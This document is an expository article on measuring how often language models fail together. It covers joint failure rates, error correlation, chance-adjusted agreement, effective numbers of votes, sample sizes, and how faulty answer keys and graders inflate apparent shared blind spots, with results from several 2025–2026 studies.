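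On the HuggingFace leaderboard, models formed two clusters that matched their developers, families and training methods more closely than their accuracy or strongest subjects. This is good evidence of shared ancestry among open models. On the Helm leaderboard, however, models differed mainly in overall ability, and Jo and colleagues could not tell whether they were independent or all alike.

Several tests can help separate the explanations:

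- **Ask people the same questions.** If people choose the same wrong option, the question is probably misleading for anyone. If only models choose it, their training is a more likely cause.
- **Compare related and unrelated models of equal accuracy.** Shared ancestry should make related models agree more on questions of the same difficulty.
- **Vary the training data.** A developer can train similar models with and without a particular source, then test them on facts from it.
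- **Check the answer key.** Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right.
- **Reorder the options.** Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

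Faulty answer keys could also help explain why more accurate models share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and every good model gives the same correct answer to them. Those questions would make up a tenth of the apparent errors for a model that scores 70%, but half for a model that scores 94%. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, so they probably explain only part of the trend.

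Newer evidence suggests that faulty answer keys and a simple shared bias don't fully explain why models make similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate 529 quantities. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Faulty answer keys accounted for little of this. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, but most of the 105 pairs were unrelated, so a family effect would be hard to detect. The cause could still be shared training text or something about the questions.

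When models fail together, the damage is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If they fail because they share training data, a model trained on different data may help. If a question would mislead any model, the buyer needs another kind of check, such as a calculation or a measurement.

### Shared causes among client teams

Ethereum's client teams also share a specification and some libraries, and they learned from similar textbooks. Ghanem says the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment were correlated because people with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem.

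The causes of shared mistakes are easier to inspect in client teams than in models. The specification is public, and when a rule is wrong, as on Sepolia, developers can find and correct it. The clients' source code is public too, so anyone can list the libraries they use or see whether one team copied another's work. Most of what models share is closer to an engineer's education, which affects all of the engineer's work but is hard to trace in any one mistake.

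## Measuring how often models fail together

Outsiders can rarely trace what two models share, but anyone with access to both can count how often they fail on the same inputs. Choosing the inputs, grading the answers and picking a statistic take more care than the counting. The choice of statistic matters because the same two models can look diverse by one and redundant by another.

### Running the test

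The test has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as a failure before seeing any answers. A refusal or a timeout may be harmless in a product that can pass the request to a person, so it helps to record these separately from wrong answers.
2. Draw inputs at random from the requests that the product will handle.
3. Run every model on the same inputs, with the product's own prompts and settings, and note the exact version of each model.
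4. Grade every answer as right or wrong, and keep the answer itself.
5. Compute the statistics, separately for each kind of request if the product handles several.

When the inputs come from published benchmarks, the question format alone can change how often models are found to fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested a pool of models on 79 graduate-level science questions, once as multiple choice and once with the options removed. Every multiple-choice question was answered correctly by at least one model, but all the models failed on the same 10 questions in the open version. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, since in a large pool some model is likely to pick the right option by luck.

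Automatic grading adds errors of its own. An early version of Chen's grader misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. AI graders can also be biased. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time, but a more accurate Llama model only 67%. Such a grader tends to overlook failures it shares with the models, which makes their joint failure rate look too low.

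Because models sample their outputs randomly, one run per input gives a noisy record of their failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran each model five times on every question. For each pair of models, they compared every run of one with every run of the other, which gives 25 pairings per question. If model A fails in three of its runs and model B in two, they fail together in 6 of the 25 pairings, so that question counts as 0.24 of a joint failure.

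### Joint failures in one pair of models

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions once. A fails on 100, B fails on 80, and both fail on 40.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Models A and B both fail on 40 of the 1,000 questions, a joint failure rate of 4%. For most buyers this is the rate that matters, because neither model answers these questions correctly. If the failures were independent, we would expect only 8 joint failures by the multiplication rule (0.10 × 0.08 × 1,000). The actual number is five times as high.

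To see whether chance could explain the difference, imagine scattering A's 100 failures and B's 80 at random over the 1,000 questions. The overlap then follows what statisticians call a hypergeometric distribution. Its average is 8 and its standard deviation is:

standard deviation = √(N² × p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B) / (N − 1)) ≈ 2.6

N is the number of questions, and p_A and p_B are the two error rates. The observed overlap is 32 above the average, or about 12.4 standard deviations (the z-score), so chance is not a plausible explanation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies a related test from Knight and Leveson's experiment to AI-written programs.

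A large z-score is strong evidence of dependence, but it doesn't measure how much the dependence matters. With 10,000 questions in the same proportions, the z-score would be about 39, even though the two models would fail together at the same rate.

#### Error correlation and its limits

Phi measures the strength of the dependence without growing with the size of the test:

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

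Here p_AB is the joint failure rate. For A and B, phi is (0.04 − 0.008)/0.0814, or about 0.39.

Phi can reach 1 only if both models have the same error rate. The joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, so A and B can share at most 80 failures, which would give a phi of 0.88. If they shared none, phi would be about −0.10. The limits are tighter for models with very different error rates. If one model fails on 20% of questions and another on 1%, phi can't rise above 0.20 even if the better model never fails alone, and a buyer might mistake that low value for a sign of diversity.

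Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, deal with this by dividing phi by its maximum, which gives 0.44 for A and B. They also compute coverage, the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by getting the question right:

coverage = 1 − p_AB / min(p_A, p_B)

A exposes 40 of B's 80 errors, so its coverage is 50%. B exposes 60 of A's 100 errors, so its coverage is 60%. Coverage is easier to explain to a manager than phi, but it doesn't show how common the remaining errors are. For example, a pair with 50% coverage could share 40 failures in 1,000 questions or 40 in a million.

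#### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Two models can both be wrong and still disagree, in which case comparing their answers reveals that there is an error. Suppose the 1,000 questions each have four options, and A and B choose the same wrong option on 28 of their 40 joint failures. Comparing their answers would flag the other 12.

Tieman and Markou split this kind of agreement into two factors. A and B are both wrong on 40 of the 140 questions that at least one of them gets wrong, or 29%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 70% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 20%, the share of those 140 questions on which comparing the two models' answers would not reveal an error. Kim and colleagues reported only the second factor.

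Two models will sometimes pick the same wrong answer by chance, and how often depends on how tempting each wrong option is. Tieman and Markou estimate the rate of chance matches from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves habits such as favoring the first option. Both methods need many questions that both models got wrong. One comparison in the 2026 paper had only 12, too few for a statistically significant result.

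### Adjusting agreement for chance

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A and B give the same answer to 888 of the 1,000 questions, the 860 that both get right and the 28 with matching errors, so observed agreement is 0.888. Two independent models with the same accuracies would both be right on 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 of the questions and would choose the same wrong option out of three on 0.10 × 0.08 × 1/3 = 0.003. Expected agreement is 0.831, and CAPA is about 0.34. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

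The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models that lean slightly different ways don't count as fully disagreeing. On questions with only two options, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The simpler calculation then gives 0.39 for A and B and is identical to an older measure called error consistency.

CAPA doesn't separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. If A and B gave different wrong answers on all 40 joint failures, comparing their answers would catch every failure, but CAPA would still be 0.17 because the models are right together more often than chance predicts. The formula also assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues suggest treating the chance of a matching wrong answer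 as zero, but someone still has to decide whether two differently worded answers match.

#### Why more accurate models look more alike

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar, and this held in all 14 subjects of one question set. The trend was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions. For example, the base versions of one Falcon model and one Llama model had a CAPA of 0.04, and their instruction-tuned versions had 0.17. This fits the suspicion that shared tuning data makes models alike, though the example covers only one pair of models.

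Question difficulty could also produce such a trend. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest, and concluded that difficulty was not a major factor. But much of the excess agreement their method finds disappears when measured against Jo and colleagues' baseline, which allows for difficulty.

In the running example, the number of excess joint failures depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are hard, and A fails on 90 of them and B on 72. Even if their failures are independent within this group, we should expect them to fail together on about 90 × 72/200 = 32 of those questions. Measured against this new baseline, the excess falls from 32 joint failures to about 8. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of joint failures, accounting for some set of hidden question properties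 would make the models look independent.

The joint failure rate of 4% needs no baseline, so a buyer can use it without settling this dispute.

### Whether to look for lower correlation or fewer errors

Rearranging the formula for phi splits the joint failure rate into two parts:

p_AB = p_A p_B + φ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

For A and B, the first part is 0.8% and the second is 3.2%. A buyer can lower the joint failure rate by finding a second model that makes fewer errors or one that makes different errors, but a loss on one can cancel out a gain on the other. If the buyer replaces B with a model that is less correlated with A (phi = 0.29) but fails on 12% of questions, the new pair still fails together on 4.0% of questions.

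#### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues used this formula to test the common advice to pair models from different families. The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights. They made true and false claims from five datasets. Some were simple statements, such as that a city is in a particular country, and others followed a passage or a film review. They counted a joint failure when both models accepted a false claim, and divided the number of joint failures by the total number of false claims.

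They took each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from probes. A probe is a simple classifier that they trained to tell true claims from false ones using the numbers inside the model as it processed a claim. They used mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the average internal numbers for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which use logistic regression.

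| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept a false claim, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept a false claim, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation between their failures, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell by less than a percentage point with one type of probe and rose slightly with the other. The correlation part of the formula accounts for only about half of these joint failures, so a reduction of this size lowers the rate by about one percentage point. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

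The comparison was slightly biased against cross-family pairs because two of the families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the rate was still 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with mass-mean probes, and 8.4% for both with logistic probes. When they also matched the models by size, neither difference was statistically significant.

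Choosing the least correlated pair of models could lead to more shared failures. On the simple factual statements, the least correlated pair accepted 4.9% of false claims together, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. The models in the least correlated pair were also weaker, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues compared asking the models with reading them through mass-mean probes, adjusting both methods to accept the same share of claims. Joint acceptance of false claims was 13.3% with the models' answers and 9.1% with the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The rate expected if the models' errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, the second model exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

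These models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, and some are old, so the rates may not hold for current models in ordinary use. But the formula holds for any pair, so buyers have good reason to measure error rates as well as correlation before paying extra for a model from a different family.

### Testing without an answer key

Grading is usually the most expensive part of the test, and for some requests nobody knows the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without knowing the correct answers, that two models share at least some errors.

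The method pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on how often both models accept the false claim.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. On 10 of them, both models accept the false claim, and on 6 of those 10, both also accept the true one. The method can identify only those 6 without an answer key, so it gives a lower bound of 6%, while the actual rate is 10%.

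The bound can't detect a shared error that is consistent. If both models wrongly accept that 61 is the larger number and reject that it is the smaller, their verdicts look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabeled verdicts can find these errors without further assumptions about which claims are true.

The share of joint errors that the bound detects depends heavily on the models. It detected 71% to 98% of the joint errors in the models' raw answers, depending on the dataset, but partly because many models said yes too often. With that tendency removed, it detected 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. A high bound therefore proves there is a problem, but joint errors can still be common when the bound is low, especially among models trained to be consistent. The claims in each pair must also be true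 opposites, because a badly written pair with two true claims would count as an error when there was none.

A reviewer checking claims that both models accept can start with those the models are least confident about. Gorbett and colleagues ranked such claims by the lower of two probes' confidence levels. In the lowest-ranked tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% overall. New claims can be ranked without knowing whether they are true, although training the probes did require labeled data.

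Tieman and Markou looked for a way to shortlist diverse models with less testing. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, as a zip program shrinks files with repeated patterns, then removed the effects of answer length and character frequency. Pairs of models whose answers compressed less well together were less likely to share wrong answers on ten benchmarks, but the correlation averaged only −0.22. That may be enough to choose which models to test first, but it can't replace testing whether they make the same errors.

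### Measuring a panel of models

With more than two models, people often look for one number to describe the whole panel. The effective number of votes is popular:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average error correlation between pairs. The formula, which comes from survey statistics, gives the number of independent votes that would cancel as much random error when averaged as the k models' votes do. Averaging cancels less error when votes are correlated, so for A and B the formula gives 2/1.39, or about 1.4 votes.

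If the average correlation stays the same, adding models can't raise the result above 1/φ, which is about 2.6 votes at a φ of 0.39. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine AI judges and checked it with a second method, because the formula works best when all pairs are about equally correlated. A panel made up of a model, an exact copy of it and an unrelated model shows the difficulty with unequal correlations. It has two distinct sources of information, but the formula gives 1.8 votes and the second method gives 1.5.

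The effective number of votes also doesn't measure accuracy. Two independent models that each fail half the time count as two votes, yet they fail together on 25% of questions, compared with 4% for A and B. A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

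#### The all-wrong rate

Systems that choose among models' answers, by voting or by routing each request to one model, can't be right when every model is wrong. Chen therefore recommends measuring the all-wrong rate directly, and shows that no set of pairwise statistics can determine it for three or more models.

To see why, suppose a third model, C, fails on 80 of the 1,000 questions and shares 40 failures with A and 40 with B. Those figures fit both cases below.

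| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that A, B and C fail | 100, 80 and 80 | 100, 80 and 80 |
| Joint failures for each pair | 40 | 40 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Questions that all three fail | 0 | 40 |
| Questions that at least two fail | 120 | 40 |

In case 1, each pair fails together on a different 40 questions. A perfect router would never be wrong, but a majority vote could fail on 12% of questions, more often than any of the three models alone. In case 2, all three models fail on the same 40 questions, so a majority vote and a perfect router would both fail on 4%. A buyer who looked only at pairwise figures couldn't tell whether to build a vote or a router.

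Chen measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The prediction was accurate for a pool of two models and got worse as the pool grew, because there were a few problems that no model solved.

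A low all-wrong rate shows only that the pool usually contains a right answer, which the system still has to identify. Adding a program that guesses at random among four options would cut the rate by about a quarter but give the buyer nothing of value.

### How many inputs the test needs

A and B both failed on 40 of 1,000 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for their joint failure rate is about 2.9% to 5.4%. The 95% interval for coverage, which is calculated from B's 80 errors, is about 39% to 61%.

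Rarer failures require much larger tests. If the true joint failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n random inputs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below ε, a tester needs enough inputs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula to determine when a rate can be treated as zero in practice. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 inputs without a joint failure. If one joint failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,400 inputs in total.

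A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n inputs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A test of 1,000 questions with no joint failures therefore shows only that the joint failure rate is probably below 0.3%. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in a 1983 paper that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

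A pair also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 inputs without a joint failure. At 1 in 100,000, it has a 74% chance.

The tester can save money by running the second model only on inputs that the first fails. If A fails on 1% of 30,000 inputs, B runs on only 300, and the pair passes if B gets all 300 right. Someone still has to check all 30,000 of A's answers, and B's overall error rate remains unknown.

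Adding more models does not make up for testing them on too few inputs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which ten AI judges voted on the same 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent made the evidence look more certain than it was, because the votes covered only 100 cases.

#### What the sample has to represent

These limits assume that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the models will receive in use. Thirty thousand questions from a public benchmark may not represent what a company's customers ask, and even with a random sample, the limits don't apply when an attacker searches for the worst input.

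Even a good sample will miss some rare kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind. A rough estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs tested. If staff sort A and B's joint failures by kind and find 10 kinds that appear only once in 1,000 questions, the chance that the next question reveals a new kind is about 1%. Many one-off failures are therefore a sign that testing should continue.

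#### Repeating the test after an update

A measured joint failure rate applies only to the model versions tested. When a vendor updates a model, the new version may fail on different inputs, even if its average accuracy is the same or better. Chen recorded dated versions of each model for this reason, and a buyer can ask for a fixed version where the vendor offers one.

If only A changes, the tester can reuse B's stored answers and needs to run and grade only the new A on the same inputs. The inputs also go out of date as customers' requests change. A spot check of 300 inputs after each update is practical and can catch a large decline, but if it finds no joint failures, the tester knows only that the joint failure rate is probably below 1%.

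## What measurements of current models show

Published measurements of joint failure seem to contradict one another. In one study, nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. In another, 67 models attempted 330 mathematics problems, and each problem was solved by at least one model. Much of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities, and some came from a grading mistake.

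Kohli asked nine AI judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. In September 2026, Chen corrected the mathematics results on a project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026).

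| | Kohli, sentence pairs | Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | Chen, mathematics (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 15 | 67 |
| Questions | 1,000 | 305 | 330 |
| Average model's accuracy | 67.5% | 74.6% | no data |
| Majority vote's accuracy | 72.0% | 84.3% | no data |
| Best model's accuracy | 71.8% | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| At least one model right | 94.9% | 98.4% | 100% |

In the first two studies, the vote beat the average model by about 5 and 10 percentage points. It matched the best model in one study and fell well short of it in the other. Voting therefore helps a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, but a buyer who has tested the models may do as well or better with a single one.

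### How far votes fall short of independence

The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation (phi) of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Voting gave 72% accuracy, and Kohli estimates that it would have given about 94% if judges with the same habits had made independent errors. Agreement was also weaker evidence of correctness than it might seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Gorbett and colleagues found that as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

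Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The two most correlated judges in Kohli's panel were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than before, because the best judges tended to fail on the same pairs. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

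The results of Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, are roughly consistent with those of the previous study, although the correlation they report looks much higher. They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. A latent correlation assumes that a hidden score lies behind each yes-or-no verdict and estimates how closely the scores move together. A latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a phi of about 0.41 if each model errs half the time, and somewhat less if errors are rarer.

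At that level of correlation, adding judges soon stops improving accuracy. If each judge is right 80% of the time, Li and Hai's formula implies that the majority verdict of even an unlimited number of judges would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. The correlations varied widely between pairs, though, so the average is a poor guide to any particular panel.

On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 independent models with the same scores would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, mainly because wrong answers clustered. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% is somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, and it isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models.

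Correlation is only part of the reason the vote did worse than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, but each had one vote, so eight weaker models that chose the same wrong option could outvote the seven strongest. Kohli's judges were closer in ability, and their vote was about as accurate as the best judge. Even so, for six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the panel more accurate.

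### Disputed answers

In Kohli's test, the correct answer is the one chosen most often by 100 people, and a third of the sentence pairs came from those on which people disagreed most. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would predict fewer than one. But 36 of the 51 came from the most disputed third, and on 22 of them, fewer than half the people had chosen the correct answer. Many of these cases are closer to differences of opinion than to failures.

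Disputed answers can't explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also tested them on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the answer key doesn't come from a poll. They were worth 1.99 votes there, and the panel scored 92.7%, while the best single judge scored 95.5%.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favors people because the same people's opinions define the right answers.

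### Grading errors that look like shared blind spots

The 5.2% all-wrong rate given earlier was an error, and the corrected count is 0 of 330 mathematics problems. The rate came from Chen's first release, in June 2026, which reported that all 67 models had failed on 17 of the problems. An audit traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation: 16 grading defects and one truncated answer. In some cases, the grader could not match any response to an answer-key entry such as "x=5" or "864 inches²".

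The audit also changed the results on other tests:

- **Harder mathematics, science and programming.** No question defeated every model on MATH-Hard, AIME (a high-school mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science) or a set of competition programming problems. The programming result required special checkers for problems with more than one correct output.
- **MMLU-Pro.** All the models missed 1 of 124 questions on this broad academic test when they had to answer directly. Reviewers who did not know the results judged that question ambiguous.
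- **Science questions without options.** The first release reported that all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions. Most of those 10 made no sense without their options. Of the 54 questions that passed a screen for this problem, none defeated every model. The count rises to four under the strictest grading rule, which requires all five AI graders to agree.

Chen had treated the 17 problems as evidence that correlations between pairs of models understate how often a large pool fails together. The mathematical argument still holds, since pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. But the grading defects had produced the pattern in the data. Statistics can show that a grader marked many models wrong on the same question, but not whether the models or the grader made the mistake.

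#### Why large pools make the problem worse

If a question has a broken answer key, every model is marked wrong on it, however many models there are. Questions that every model actually gets wrong become rarer as the pool of models grows, so broken questions make up a rising share of the apparent joint failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions have a broken key, and each model fails independently on 10% of the others. Two models would both fail about 10 of the other 990 questions, and three models would all fail about 1, so the broken questions' share of apparent joint failures would rise from about 50% to about 91%.

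| Models in the pool | Genuine all-wrong questions | Broken questions | Share of apparent all-wrong questions that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 10 | 91% |

Real models' failures are correlated, so the share would rise more slowly, but in the same direction.

Broken answer keys also inflate the measured correlation between two models' errors, especially when the models are accurate. If two models fail independently on 1% of sound questions and another 1% of questions have a broken key, their measured phi is about 0.50. The broken keys alone produce this correlation, which is higher than the average in Kohli's panel.

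#### Other audits

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks. On three that draw on public sources, the physicists examined 152 cases in which the original graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, and found that only four were the model's mistakes. In one case, a grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is equal.

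Correcting the questions and grading greatly reduced apparent joint failures. On the 100 PRISM-Physics questions, the original grading credited Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with solving 20, 24 and 24 in four attempts, so all three must have "failed" together on at least 32. After the physicists removed flawed questions and changed the grading, the models missed 7, 3 and 4 of the remaining 74, so they failed together on at most 3. Genuine errors were more common on questions that experts had written to be difficult, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, where the same models averaged between 65% and 79% on 116 corrected physics questions.

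The Colombian benchmark had been through several rounds of expert review, and only five of its questions were missed by all 15 models. Manrique and colleagues attribute one of these misses to a document the models never received, one to ambiguous wording and one to a contested legal doctrine. The other two look more like a real shared weakness. The right answers were "both" and "none", and the models tended to choose a specific, plausible option instead.

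### How to check an apparent blind spot

Anyone who measures joint failure should read every question that all the models miss before calling it a shared blind spot. There are usually few enough to read in an afternoon, and a mistake here can affect the choice of design. The check has five steps:

1. List the questions that every model missed, along with those that all but one or two missed.
2. Read the question, the answer key and the models' full answers, not just the scores.
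3. Sort the cases by cause. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, names three common ones: ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading faults, such as rejecting "4.00" when the key says "4". Truncated answers and missing documents need categories too.
4. Mix in some questions that every model got right, and don't tell the reviewers which are which.
5. Correct or remove the faulty questions, grade all the models again and recompute the statistics.

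The fourth step guards against a one-sided audit. If reviewers look only at apparent failures, they will find right answers that the grader rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. If two models share a misconception with the person who wrote the answer key, both will receive full marks. The physicists' review of the public-source benchmarks had this limitation because it started from answers that graders had rejected.

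Agreement among the models can't settle whether an answer key is wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, examined medical exam questions that twelve models all missed, and flagged those on which at least eight gave the same answer. That is a sensible way to decide which questions to review first, but models can agree either because the key is wrong or because they share a misconception, so someone who knows the subject has to work out the answer independently.

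A benchmark can mark correct answers wrong over trivial differences in format. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes one that accepted "$5" but not "5 dollars" or "$5.00". A test set that a buyer's busy staff put together in a week will probably have similar faults.

### Shared errors that remain

Some shared errors remain after this kind of check. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 5.5% of quantities whose official answers looked doubtful, the average shared error changed by only 5.3%. Averaging estimates from 30 such models would cancel only about as much random error as averaging estimates from 1.65 independent models.

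*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) scored trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek against what the market did, a test that doesn't depend on someone's answer key. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 64.9% for independent models. This is an extreme case and may have a simple cause, since three models that always predicted a rise would make the same errors whatever their reasoning. Whatever the cause, an investor who took their agreement as confirmation could lose money.

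*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests models on basic tasks, is more encouraging. The 18 models tested rarely all failed the same prompt. On the 385 prompts that at least one model answered wrongly, an average of about four models did. Of the 5,823 failed runs, 95% were wrong answers and only 0.1% were faults in the test software, so nearly all the failures were the models' own. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so they may be weak evidence about errors on text.

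### Having the right answer and finding it

When many models choose among a few options, at least one will nearly always be right, even if they all guess. If 15 models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. So Manrique and colleagues' 98.4% figure isn't enough to show, as they conclude, that the models collectively "know" the answer but no vote can recover it. Similarly, nine judges guessing among three labels would include a right answer 97.4% of the time, more often than Kohli's judges did.

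Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, missed 29 of the 305 law questions. On 24 of those, at least one of the 14 other models was right. To benefit from those correct answers, a system would have to identify when to overrule Gemini and which other model's answer to use, without changing Gemini's 276 correct answers. The majority vote sometimes overruled Gemini, and it got 19 fewer questions right than Gemini did alone.

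Chen's mathematics problems have no answer options, so guessing is much less likely to succeed. But a router could gain little on them, because the best model missed only about 4 of the 330 problems. Between them, the other models solved all of those, but the router would have to find them among hundreds that the best model could already solve.

This resolves most of the apparent conflict. The all-wrong rate limits how accurate any method of choosing among the models' answers can be, while error correlation and unequal ability affect how close a vote comes to that limit. A vote can therefore be less accurate than the best model alone, even when the all-wrong rate is near zero.

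#### When the right answers agree and the wrong ones don't

The answer format also matters, because the correct answer can win a vote when wrong answers are scattered, whether the vote is between models or between repeated runs of one model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that this can happen even when errors are strongly correlated.

In one example from *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) asked five chatbots what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Gemini and Grok gave the correct answer, $53,892.27. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45. The three wrong answers all differed, so the most common answer was right. If the question had been multiple choice with one tempting wrong option, all three might have chosen it.

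Across 500 such calculations, the correlation between the chatbots' errors was about 0.40 to 0.65, at least as high as in Kohli's panel. Herambourg and colleagues nonetheless see the models as partly complementary because they made different kinds of errors. Some errors were small, since rounding accounted for 35% of all errors and answers had to match every displayed digit to be graded correct.

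#### Between monoculture and multiplicity

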